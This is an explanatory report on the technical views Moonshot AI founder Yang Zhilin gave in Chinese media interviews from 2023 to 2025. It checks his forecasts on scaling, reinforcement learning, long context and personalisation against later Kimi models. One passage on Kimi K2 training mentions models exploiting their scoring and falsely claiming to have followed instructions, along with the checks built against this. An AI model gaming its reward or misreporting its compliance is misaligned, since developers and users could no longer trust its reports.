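# Yang Zhilin's interviews with Chinese technology media, 2023–2025

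## Who is Yang Zhilin, and which of his interviews are on record?

Yang Zhilin (杨植麟), born in 1992 in Shantou, in southern China, is a computer scientist and founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi language models. Between 2023 and 2025 he gave a small number of interviews to Chinese technology media, explaining why he expected AI to keep improving and what his company was betting on. He has since become much better known abroad. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means programming the visible part of websites and apps.

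Yang graduated at the top of his computer science class at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 2019, according to Tech Buzz China's profile *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). O'Brien (2026) reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* that Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of Yang's two supervisors at Carnegie Mellon, later called K3 a "huge win" for open-source AI. As a student, Yang interned at Google Brain and Meta's AI laboratory, and in 2016 he co-founded his first company, Recurrent AI.

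He is known in academia mainly for two 2019 papers about the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Transformer-XL lets a model carry information from one stretch of text to the next, so it can use a longer context. XLNet trains a model to predict the words of a passage in many different orders, which teaches it to use the text on both sides of a gap. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, a translated interview, calls him the first author of both, though he shared first authorship of Transformer-XL with Zihang Dai. He also contributed to Pangu and Wudao, two of China's earliest large models.

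Moonshot AI was founded in the spring of 2023, on 1 March according to one Chinese press account and in April according to Tech Buzz China. Its Chinese name, 月之暗面, means "dark side of the moon" and comes from the Pink Floyd album (Yang once played drums in a band). In October 2023 the company launched Kimi, a chat assistant that accepted 200,000 Chinese characters of input. Alibaba, Tencent and Sequoia China invested, and the company's valuation reached about $3.3 billion in late 2024 and reportedly $20 billion in May 2026. Its K2 model, released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters and by that September ranked in the top ten on international leaderboards, according to The Wire China (2025). A later model, K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

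### The terms he uses

Readers need a few technical terms to follow Yang's answers. Software splits text or other data into tokens before a language model processes it. A token can be a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of data to predict the next token by giving a probability to every possible one. Yang gives the example of a question about the capital of China. A good model puts about 99% of the probability on 北, the first character of Beijing, but in the middle of a novel it spreads the probability over many candidates.

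The phrase "scaling law" comes up repeatedly. It refers to the regular fall in a model's prediction error as its parameters, training data and training computation grow. The fall is smooth enough that a laboratory can train several small models, plot their errors on a curve and estimate how well a far larger model will predict before paying to train it. Computation here means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, in a training run. ChinaTalk at one point expands FLOPs as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the size of a run.

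In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and training rewards its good attempts to make similar ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer. Where no such check exists, developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to score the attempts. Fine-tuning, another term Yang uses often, means training a finished model further for a particular task or user.

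Context length is the amount of input a model can take into account at once; for K3 it is a million tokens. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. Journalists usually call such models "open source", as O'Brien does, although a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Yang describes it as his company's purpose but gives no strict definition, so it is hard to test his remarks about how near AGI is.

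### The conversations in order of date

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), a Chinese account covering technology companies, published the fullest interview text on 21 February 2024. Three interviewers, who sign as Tianyi, Penny and Guangmi, talked with Yang for two hours about how a new company could overtake OpenAI. They discussed scaling, models that handle images and video, the prospect of an AI "super app", and hiring. The complete Chinese text survives, so readers can check any translation against it.

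The conversation probably took place about two months before publication. Yang mentions that word2vec, an early method of representing words as numbers, had recently won a prize, which the NeurIPS conference awarded in December 2023. He also says that Moonshot was already working on long inputs at the beginning of "the year" and that the subject had become popular only in the last month or two. That fits December 2023 well but would make little sense in February 2024. His "one year" forecasts should therefore run from about the end of 2023.

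Overseas Unicorn appears to belong to Shixiang (拾象), an investment and research firm founded by Li Guangmi, presumably the Guangmi among the interviewers. An investor in technology companies has reasons to stay on good terms with a founder like Yang, whether or not it holds shares in his company.

Yang spoke with Cao Xi, co-founder of the investment firm Monolith Management and a former Sequoia China executive, on the podcast First Push (第一推动). AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, which gives a condensed English account of the interview, says it was his first podcast appearance. The recording date is uncertain. In August 2025, AI Proem wrote that the interview took place "over a year ago" and dated one of the questions to 2024. But Yang says in it that applications like GPT had reached ordinary users "since last year", and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a recording in late 2023 is also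 possible.

Cao was not a neutral interviewer. Monolith (砺思资本) joined the funding round of more than $1 billion that Alibaba led for Moonshot in February 2024, according to Chinese press reports, and Cao's former employer was also a backer. A greater difficulty is that AI Proem puts some of Yang's sentences in quotation marks and paraphrases the rest. The view that open source would help to decentralise AI, for instance, appears only in paraphrase, so readers cannot tell how closely the wording follows his.

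In September 2024 Yang sat on a panel at Apsara (云栖), the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business. The moderator was Zhang Peng, who founded the technology outlet Geek Park and its community for entrepreneurs, Founder Park. He shares his name with the head of Zhipu, one of Moonshot's Chinese competitors. The other speakers were Jiang Daxin, founder of the model company StepFun, and Zhu Jun, chief scientist of Shengshu, which makes video models.

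Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* is an English transcript. The event's date is not given, but Jiang says that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, was released the week before, and o1 came out on 12 September. Much of the discussion was about o1, so Yang was reacting to news a few days old. He spoke in short turns between other speakers, at an event hosted by one of his largest investors.

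The next text comes from a press session that Moonshot held on 16 November 2024, a year to the day after it opened Kimi to the general public. The company presented k0-math, a model for mathematical reasoning, at the session. Two outlets published separate records of the questions and answers. The business news site 36Kr published a report by Yong Yi, which appeared in English as KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. APPSO, the AI channel of the technology site ifanr, posted a partial transcript in Chinese on 19 November.

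At the time, investors in Recurrent AI, Yang's earlier company, had reportedly begun arbitration against him, and Moonshot had cut back its products for foreign markets. KrASIA writes that Yang stuck to discussing the new model and its technology, and that the only business figure he disclosed was Kimi's 36 million users in October.

The next interview on record came a year later, when 36Kr reported on a question session of 11 November 2025 on Reddit, in which users asked the questions and the whole exchange was in writing. Moonshot had released K2 with open weights during that year, so the earlier interviews all predate the release.

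Yang also gave long interviews to Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News. No full text of a one-to-one interview with Geek Park or the business outlet LatePost (晚点) was available.

### Editing, translation and the hosts' interests

The press session is the only occasion for which two outlets' versions can be compared. They agree closely on the main technical points. In both, Yang says that pre-training had room for another half to one generation of models and that the emphasis would move to reinforcement learning. They differ more on details, such as when he decided to concentrate on Kimi alone. In APPSO's version he answers "February or March", while in KrASIA's he says March or April, then widens this to between February and April.

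The order of the answers also differs. APPSO prints a separate question about the distance to AGI, and Yang replies that the field is still at an early stage. In KrASIA, the same remark comes at the end of an answer about Moonshot's core mission that mostly discusses keeping users. KrASIA says it edited and consolidated the excerpts, and its English text is adapted from 36Kr's Chinese. The substance of an answer is therefore reasonably safe to use, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on its exact wording or on the connections Yang seems to draw.

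The worst translation errors involve large sums of money, because Chinese has units for ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿) where English has millions and billions. In the Overseas Unicorn interview, Yang puts the cost of reaching AGI at 百亿美元, on the order of ten billion dollars. ChinaTalk translates this as "tens of billions", which is close enough, but another English version has "hundreds of billions", which is far too high.

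ChinaTalk makes a similar mistake with the interviewers' figures. The interviewers suggested that training a model of the 2025 generation might cost several billion dollars and that the search for AGI was a gamble of a hundred billion. The translation gives tens of billions and a trillion, ten times too much in both cases. Sums from these interviews are worth checking against the Chinese before quoting them.

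Looser translations can also change the tone of a remark. Yang sees some merit in what he calls 东方的效用主义, literally "Eastern utilitarianism", meaning an attention to commercial value that he found lacking in OpenAI. ChinaTalk translates this as an "Asian mindset towards commercialization", which is a fair guess at the meaning but loses the philosophical term.

The hosts' interests seem to have affected some subjects more than others. The Overseas Unicorn interviewers raised objections to Yang's ideas, asking whether a statistical model could lead to AGI at all and whether investors could tell whose technical vision was best. They were easier on him about his company. When he said that Moonshot's handling of long inputs beat OpenAI's in many specific scenarios, they did not ask for test results but moved on to what kind of story a model company should tell its investors.

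## How did he expect AI models to keep improving?

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that in 70 or 80 years of AI research, only scaling had really worked. He meant increasing computation, data and model size together, with an architecture that could benefit from all three. He made the same point seven months later on the Apsara panel, but by then his idea of what to scale had begun to change.

Yang thought an architecture was worth scaling only if it kept improving as it grew and could handle many kinds of task. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, met only the first condition. It learns to fill in missing words, and Yang said it could not write an article no matter how much it was scaled. Transformers that predict the next token met both conditions for text, but not yet for all kinds of digital data.

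### The formula, and two ways to change it

Researchers usually write the scaling law for pre-training like this:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict text. The other letters are constants, and α and β are typically around 0.3. At that value, halving either of the last two terms takes about ten times as many parameters or tokens.

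A second formula estimates how much compute training takes. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction, so training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs. Doubling the parameters therefore doubles the compute if the number of tokens stays the same.

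A mixture of experts avoids part of this computation by dividing much of the network into blocks, called experts, and sending each token through only a few of them. The computation then depends on the active parameters, but the inactive ones also help lower the loss. Yang described this as a second scaling law, under which a developer can add parameters while keeping FLOPs constant.

Moonshot later reported measurements of the effect in *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025), the technical report on its trillion-parameter model, which activates about 32 billion parameters per token. In small trial runs, adding experts while keeping the active parameters fixed consistently lowered the loss. A model with 48 times as many experts as it used for any one token reached a given loss with 1.69 times less computation than a model with a ratio of 8, but only 1.15 times less than one with a ratio of 32.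 Yang was right about the effect, but the returns diminish, and the extra experts make the engineering harder.

His claim about synthetic data is less clear. He said it allowed the amount of data to grow while the FLOPs stayed constant, which cannot be literally true, since training on more tokens takes more computation. He more plausibly meant that a model learns more per token from good synthetic text.

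Bai and colleagues tested something close to this by training an early version of K2 on the same encyclopedia text in three ways and then giving it SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It answered 23.76% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over a single rephrased version, and 28.94% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. The three runs covered roughly the same number of tokens, so the rewording itself seems to have helped. However, the comparison leaves out the computation another model used to rewrite the text, and for K2 itself the team rephrased each body of text at most twice.

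Yang did not think either technique would be enough on its own. He called it one-sided to believe that a mixture of experts would get a company to the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He also expected someone to train a dense model with a trillion parameters eventually, once running such models became cheap enough. Moonshot has instead made its models sparser. According to Kimi's launch post, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

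### Did Moonshot reach 10^26 FLOPs?

In the same interview, Yang said that the best existing models had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs to train. He was fairly confident of reaching 10^26 within a year, which would mean by about the end of 2024. K2 appeared half a year after that, and its report gives the figures needed for an estimate:

6 × 32.6 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOPs

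This is about one thirty-third of what Yang expected. The formula should count only the parameters K2 uses to process each token, which are a minority of its 1.04 trillion. Counting all of them would wrongly give 9.7 × 10^25, almost exactly his number.

The estimate covers only the computation done with the model's parameters during pre-training. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the transformer's attention layers, which add fairly little at K2's usual training length of 4,096 tokens. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic data and all the trial runs. These would have had to use more than thirty times as much computation as pre-training to make up the difference, which is very unlikely for a 2025 model.

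Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for K3 because Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used to pre-train the model, as Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) notes in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on K3's pre-training. The article puts K3's active parameters at 104.2 billion. At that size, pre-training would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOPs, ten times as many as K2 used. So it is quite possible that no Kimi model had reached Yang's figure in pre-training even by mid-2026.

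Despite the shortfall, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models in July 2025 on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Yang had also told Overseas Unicorn that every laboratory moves along the scaling law, and that companies gain their advantage by changing it to get more from the same computation. K2's result supports that view much better than it supports his forecast of computation.

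### Pulling out the data cord

Yang compared the AI of the time to a black box with two cords, one supplying power and the other data. The box produced intelligence as long as it had both, but data was running short because people have written a limited amount of good text. He thought the next generation of AI would have to turn electricity alone into intelligence.

He expected text to run short in 2024 and thought that images and video might delay this by a year or two. After that, models would have to produce their own data. This was already relatively easy in mathematics and programming, where problems are limited in scope, but he admitted that for general problems there were only directions to explore.

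Yang suggested that by 2026 a developer might spend ten times as much on inference as on training. Inference means running a model to produce output, which in this case would be used to train the model itself rather than to serve users. Yang described the idea as "Inference is training." He thought it would also ease the energy problem, and said it broke no laws of physics. Training requires thousands of connected chips in one place, whereas the work of generating text can be split among many smaller sites, which would spread the demand for electricity without reducing it.

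The ratio implies a great deal of waste. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it about six. For generation to use ten times the computation of training, a model would have to write about thirty tokens for every one it learned from and throw away the rest. That is conceivable in reinforcement learning, where most attempts at a hard problem fail, but it is a long way from simply training on everything the model writes. (Yang spoke of cost, and since chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, the ratio in money could be easier to reach.)

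Some evidence from K3 suggests that he had the direction right. Xu Youyang (许有阳, 2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating the model. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which an AI agent can install software, edit files and run tests. These sandboxes could spend up to 98% of their existence waiting for the model to produce its next step. But that figure is a maximum and measures elapsed time rather than computation, so it cannot confirm a ratio of ten to one.

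### From o1 to k0-math

At Apsara in September 2024, according to Geopolitechs' transcript, Yang said that before OpenAI's o1, many researchers had worked on reinforcement learning for language models without knowing whether it would keep improving with scale. He thought o1 had shown that this was at least feasible, though progress looked less regular and certain than GPT-4's. This mattered to him because it might determine whether AI multiplied productivity by ten or raised it by 5 or 10%.

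He called open-ended reinforcement learning the next milestone and "likely the last major problem" on the way to AGI. In this form of training, a model would act in real environments with real users, plan for itself and complete whole tasks. When Zhang Peng asked whether to expect breakthroughs within 18 months, Yang answered "absolutely".

Zhu Jun, speaking on the same panel, said that moving from mathematics to open-ended tasks is hard because the reward is less clear. A proof or a piece of code is straightforward to reward, but people disagree about what makes a good story. He added that training a model on its reasoning steps, and not just its final answer, requires experts to label every step.

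By November Yang was more definite about the cause of the slowdown in pre-training. He told reporters that from the first transformer to GPT-4, the main problem had been how to add computation, but that computation alone no longer helped much because good data was scarce. According to KrASIA, he estimated that more than twenty years of the internet had produced "tens of terabytes of tokens" of useful data, which is probably a mistranslation of tens of trillions. K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens would fit that estimate.

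A reporter asked whether a design other than the transformer would solve the problem. Yang said no, because the limit came from the learning objective. A model that learns to predict existing text is limited by how much text there is, but one that learns from its own attempts can keep producing more to learn from. People would still have to label some examples, but he thought a hundred could help a lot if the model did the rest.

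Yang saw the reward model as the hard part. Developers already knew how to filter and score a fixed collection of text. But when a model generates its own reasoning, the reward model has to evaluate whether each thought is right, and training will reinforce any mistakes in those evaluations.

Mathematics was therefore a sensible place to begin, and k0-math, the model Moonshot presented that day, handled only mathematics. According to APPSO, the developers gave it few prepared reasoning templates and wanted it to work out its own approach to each problem and check its work. In a demonstration, it tried eight or nine approaches to a competition problem, found that none worked, and then got the answer by combining two or three of them.

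In Moonshot's own tests, k0-math outscored o1-mini and o1-preview, the two versions of o1 then open to the public, on three Chinese school and university entrance examinations and on MATH, a set that includes easier competition problems. On two harder sets, OMNI-MATH and AIME, its scores were 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores.

The model also overthought easy questions. When asked for 1+1, it checked whether the question was a trick, drew a picture, and worked the sum with apples and then hours before answering 2. Yang said that Moonshot would at first let users choose which model to use, and that a sufficiently intelligent model would later decide for itself how long to think. K2's developers took a step towards this by limiting the length of answers for each type of task and penalising attempts that exceeded the limit. But K3 launched in July 2026 with maximum thinking effort as the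 default. Lower settings were due to follow, so users would still have to choose nearly two years later.

With K2, Moonshot also tried to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. The model writes several responses and compares them in pairs against written criteria, acting as its own reward model. To keep its judgment sound, Bai and colleagues continually retrained it as a judge on problems that a program could check. They also needed criteria to stop the model from exploiting the scoring, and a separate check for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Yang seems to have been right that judging attempts was the hard part, but it is much less clear that this is the last major problem before AGI.

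### Does reinforcement learning scale well enough?

OpenAI's own charts for o1 suggest that scaling up reinforcement learning may improve a model more slowly than letting it use more computation per answer. On AIME, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take roughly 10,000 times as much training. The slower gains are not very surprising, because pre-training gives a model something to learn from at every token, while a long attempt in reinforcement learning may receive only a single score.

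The early gains required little extra computation because laboratories had been using so little for reinforcement learning. Yang also said at the press session that reinforcement learning started from a lower base, and he concluded that computation would not be the bottleneck "for a long time". That looks too optimistic, because eight months later Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart showing that it used roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, ten times as much reinforcement learning requires about 5.5 times as much computation for the whole training run.

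The best reply is that the slope can change. OpenAI's charts cover one family of methods on one kind of mathematics problem. Better reward models or a wider range of tasks might make reinforcement learning more efficient, much as mixtures of experts did for pre-training. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to use long reasoning well, so some of what they gain from thinking longer comes from that training. This is consistent with what Yang had told the Apsara panel, that inference would probably grow faster than training.

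Models kept improving. In Moonshot's tests, K3 wrote a working compiler for graphics processors from scratch, and the company used its code to train a small language model. But K3 also had more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so its success does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

K3's size also counts against Yang's forecast that pre-training had another half to one generation left, which he expected the leading models to exhaust in 2025. Moonshot was still finding large gains in 2026, and says K3's new architecture, data and training methods made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an outside analysis, interprets the company's plans as an argument that pre-training now has to catch up. In October, Deutscher (2026) reported an even larger successor in *Moonshot AI launches new flagship Kim K3.1 Pro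 model with 3T parameters*. K3 could perhaps count as the remaining generation, but it arrived later than Yang expected and does not look like the last.

### Hallucination as a scaling problem

Yang applied the same reasoning to hallucination, a model's tendency to state plausible falsehoods. When Overseas Unicorn asked him about explaining how models reach their answers, which the American company Anthropic emphasised, he replied that the real issue was trust, and that the answers of a model that almost never hallucinated would not need explaining. He thought scaling could achieve this, though not necessarily in pre-training, because alignment had its own scaling law. He seems to have used "alignment" to mean the later training that makes a model behave as its users want, which is narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety.

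He was sure the method would work if developers could find the right data. This claim is hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on not having found the data yet. He sounded more cautious in September 2024, when he listed hallucination among the problems that could hold back reinforcement learning.

Moonshot did later treat it as a training problem. Bai and colleagues trained a separate model to find sentences that make factual claims unsupported by the material in K2's context, and used its judgments as a reward. They describe the checking model as effective. But it checks only whether K2 is faithful to that material, so it helps little when K2 recalls a fact wrongly from its training.

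The SimpleQA experiment is more relevant to recall, and it gives Yang some support, because better data raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But an early version of K2 still answered fewer than three in ten questions correctly. Bai and colleagues also list hallucinations among the unsolved problems of synthetic data, since a model that rewrites a text can introduce errors. Yang's proposed remedy for scarce data can therefore make hallucinations worse.

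### What he was saying in March 2026

Two speeches from the following spring show where these ideas had led, though both were prepared and nobody challenged him on them. Li Wenyao (李文瑶, 2026) reported the first, given at Nvidia's annual GTC conference, in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*. Yang said that scaling no longer meant simply adding resources. He wanted to multiply the gains from three sources: learning more from each token, handling longer inputs, and dividing a task among many agents working in parallel.

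One answer to the data shortage is for models to learn more from each token. Yang's main example was the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Most of the industry had used Adam or a close variant since 2014. Moonshot switched to a newer optimizer, Muon, and Yang claimed that its version was twice as computationally efficient. If that is right, a model can learn as much from a fixed amount of text as it otherwise would from a considerably larger amount.

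The team had to modify Muon to train a model as large as K2. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to each other rose above 1,000, which can ruin a training run. The team therefore scaled down the responsible parameters whenever a score exceeded 100, and K2 trained on all its 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

Yang had hoped in 2024 that images and video would make up for scarce text, and at GTC he offered some evidence. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks had improved K2.5, the successor to K2, by about 2.1% on text-only tests. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) likewise found that training on text and images together helped with both. This is encouraging, but such a small gain is weak evidence that images and video could be a new source of data on the scale of the internet.

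A week later he spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. According to Li's account of the speech, *2026中关村论坛* (2026), he described building large models as turning more energy into intelligence, the same idea as the black box with only a power cord. He said developers had first relied on internet text and human labels, then turned to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2025. In the stage now beginning, he said, AI would lead the research, inventing its own training tasks, defining the rewards and exploring new architectures.

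That would give AI the task he had called the hard part in November 2024. Four months after the speech, Moonshot had made a modest start. According to Kimi's launch post, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, late in the model's development. Kernels are a favourable case because anyone can measure whether a new one is faster and still gives the right result. Choosing a reward is harder when a task has no such test.

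## Which of his bets went against prevailing opinion, and how did they turn out?

Yang thought every head of an AI company needed what he called, in English, "tech vision", the ability to judge early which technical ideas others would accept later. He told Overseas Unicorn that the industry still did not agree on the importance of long inputs, which Moonshot had started working on early. He said a company that waited until the subject was popular would have too little time to improve its own version and would "just become a follower" (ChinaTalk's translation).

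His example was OpenAI, which by 2018 had committed to what it believed was the right path and then spent years building on it. To overtake it, a rival would have to predict what GPT-5 and GPT-6 would be like and start on the foundations early. He thought many researchers were bad at this because they kept refining details and stopped paying attention to where the technology was going.

People usually credit vision to founders whose guesses came true, and forget those who committed just as early to something that failed. The interviewers also suggested that investors might be unable to tell whose vision was best. Yang replied that a vision is abstract and that a company has to prove itself with models and products. That is a fair test of a company, but a good product can come from a mixture of right and wrong judgments. Some of Yang's own judgments have turned out much better than others.

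### Long context

"Every problem is essentially a long-context problem," Yang said, and he supported this by tracing how much text each kind of model could use. Word2vec worked with about five words. Recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text in order and carry a running memory, reached about 20, and LSTMs, a type of RNN designed to forget less, reached several dozen. Transformers raised the number to several thousand, and by the time of the interview it was in the hundreds of thousands.

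Yang was right about the general trend, but this history is slightly oversimplified. LSTMs date from 1997 and word2vec from 2013, so the list is in order of context length rather than date. Yang's Transformer-XL paper also cited a finding that LSTM language models used about 200 words of context on average, well above several dozen.

Yang thought context length had its own Moore's law and would grow exponentially, as the number of transistors on a chip had. He stressed that accuracy at a given length mattered as much as the length. With a context of a billion tokens, he said, today's problems would no longer be problems. By his figures, context length grew from five words in 2013 to about 200,000 in 2023, doubling about every eight months. Reaching a billion would take a little over 12 more doublings, which at that pace would happen in the early 2030s.

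The main obstacle is the computation and memory that attention requires. In the standard version, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so an input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer. An input 5,000 times as long needs 25 million times as many. The model also stores a record of earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, which takes up more of the chips' memory as the input grows. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) found that each token generated by Kimi K2.6 cost 5.6 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

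Moonshot published its response in October 2025 as *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Yang co-authored. The paper describes a model that replaces standard attention in most layers with Kimi Delta Attention. These layers have a fixed-size memory. For each new token, a layer looks up the value its memory already associates with that token's key, compares it with the new value and writes in the difference. Older information fades, at rates that can differ across parts of the memory.

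Every fourth layer still uses full attention, which is why the team reports savings of up to 75% in the key-value cache. In Moonshot's tests, the model scored higher than a full-attention model trained in the same way, and at a million tokens it generated text up to six times as fast. The design has some outside support. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that mathematics scores were about 2 to 6 percentage points higher with Kimi Delta Attention than with a similar mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, and that the model it describes adopted Kimi Delta Attention.

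However, Kimi Linear is hard to reconcile with Yang's word "lossless". A memory of fixed size cannot hold every detail of an input that keeps growing, so the model depends on its remaining full-attention layers for an exact record. Those layers still need more memory and computation as the input gets longer. Even with the cache cut to a quarter, a billion tokens would need as much cache as 250 million would without the cut, so the design makes a million tokens much more practical, but a billion is still impractical.

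Kimi's context windows have grown less regularly than they would under a Moore's law. The figures below come from Moonshot's announcements, programmer Simon Willison's dated notes on several of its releases (2026), and Sun's newspaper profile of the company, *月之暗面* (2026).

| Release | Product | Chinese characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Kimi assistant | 200,000 | |
| March 2024 | Kimi, test version | 2 million | |
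| July 2025 | K2 | | 128,000 |
| September 2025 | K2 update | | 256,000 |
| June 2026 | K2.7 Code | | 256,000 |
| July 2026 | K3 | | about 1 million |
| October 2026 | K3.1 Pro | | 1 million |

Kimi's launch window of 200,000 Chinese characters was probably between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, so K2 started with roughly the same window 21 months later. From October 2023 to July 2026 the window grew by a factor of between five and ten, or one doubling every 10 to 14 months, and nearly all the growth came in the last year of that period. K3's window is still ten doublings short of a billion tokens, which Moonshot would reach in the middle or late 2030s at its pace so far.

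Yang was also not alone in his bet. Anthropic had offered a version of Claude with a context window of 100,000 tokens in May 2023, five months before Kimi's launch. Google announced a Gemini model with a window of a million tokens six days before Overseas Unicorn published the interview, and Kimi's main models took more than two years to match it. By October 2026, according to *Beyond Context Length* (2026), leading closed and open models supported up to a million tokens. The industry had come to share Yang's view, but Moonshot had lost its lead.

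Models also use long inputs less well than short ones. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Scores for a group including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 5 to 15 points between 128,000 tokens and a million, and other models' scores dropped much more sharply. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including Kimi Linear, and found that they got worse at tracking changing facts and learning patterns from the input as it got longer. Models that scored similarly on simple recall tests differed on these tasks.

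*LEAPS* also found that models often did worse after the later stages of training, which suggests that training for better reasoning can make them worse at using long inputs. Yang had called long text the first step of his plan and reasoning the second, and may not have expected the second to interfere with the first. There is less evidence about K3. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Moonshot published benchmark scores at a million tokens but no diagnostics of how the model's attention behaves at that length.

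Belcak and colleagues question whether long contexts are needed. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol work through long tasks, summarizing their state and restarting from the summary whenever the conversation reached a set length. Across six benchmarks, accuracy ranged from 3.7 percentage points lower to 5.6 points higher than with the full history, and most settings lost two points or less. For long documents, they stored the text in files and let the model choose which parts to read. Scores stayed about the same or improved, in one case by 40 points.

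This seriously challenges the claim that every problem is a long-context problem. A model can apparently do most of this work with a small context and good notes, much as people do. Moonshot itself used summaries, starting at 300,000 tokens, for K3's main result on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. But K3 also scored 90.4 with its full window and no summaries.

But summaries lose information. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that later has to recall the result of one coin toss in a long series. They solve this by keeping the complete record in storage and letting the model search it. So the experiments support Yang's belief that the full history can be valuable, but contrary to his view, it does not all have to be in the context at once.

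### Doing without a tokenizer

Yang also doubted that tokenizers would last. He called them a core problem for 2024, because a tokenizer designed for text may not suit images, video or the other contents of a hard drive. He agreed that a model with a long enough context could read raw bytes or pixels.

Reading bytes instead of tokens uses up a lot of context. A token of English text is about four bytes, so the input becomes about four times as long and standard attention requires about 16 times as many comparisons. K3 still has a tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

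Yang's complaint about tokenizers was still reasonable. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the tokenizers of global models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same Korean text as the tokenizer of Solar Open 2, a Korean model. At the top of that range, a million-token window holds about half as much Korean text. Developers have so far dealt with such problems by designing better tokenizers.

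### Personalisation without fine-tuning

Yang cared so much about long context because he considered personalisation the ultimate value of an AI product. He complained that ChatGPT gave much the same answer to the same prompt regardless of who asked or when. Fine-tuning a model for each user could fix this, but he thought fine-tuning might disappear in the long run. If a model could follow instructions well enough, the user's whole conversation history could be placed in its context and serve as one very long instruction. Instructions might grow from ten words to 10,000 and eventually a million.

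A billion tokens would be ample for this. Someone who exchanged 20,000 tokens a day with an assistant would take about 137 years to fill it, but only 50 days to fill K3's million tokens.

Yang expected the price of a repeated "prefix" to fall very low, since the system can store its work on text it has already processed. He was right that repetition would be much cheaper. According to Kimi's launch post, K3 costs $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million tokens of stored input. Cost is still a difficulty, because a user with a million tokens of history would pay 30 cents per message for that history alone, or $15 a day for fifty messages. Keeping the history in storage and retrieving only the relevant parts is far cheaper, and it is close to what Belcak and colleagues recommend.

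Yang's forecast has held up fairly well for individual users. In April 2025 OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to draw on a user's past conversations, so people get different answers without OpenAI training a separate model for each of them. For companies and products, the forecast was wrong as of late 2026. AI Proem reported that when K2 appeared, Perplexity's chief executive announced plans to fine-tune it. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor turned out to have built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Willison quotes Moonshot's statement that Cursor accessed the model through a hosted platform for reinforcement learning, under an authorised commercial partnership.

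Moonshot fine-tunes its models too. K2.5 is K2 trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, and K2.7 Code is a version of K2 specialised for programming. One good reason for this is that an instruction can tell a model what a user wants but is much less effective at teaching it a skill it lacks. Fine-tuning is also done once, while a long instruction takes up memory every time it is used. And even K3 does not follow instructions as reliably as Yang's plan requires. Moonshot warns that it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when their intent is ambiguous.

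Yang still wants personalisation but now presents it differently. Sun quotes him in June 2026 as saying that everyone should have the chance to customise a model and that no single technology company should define how people use it. He was explaining why Moonshot publishes its model weights, which makes it easier for others to do the fine-tuning he had expected to disappear.

### Users as a source of scaling

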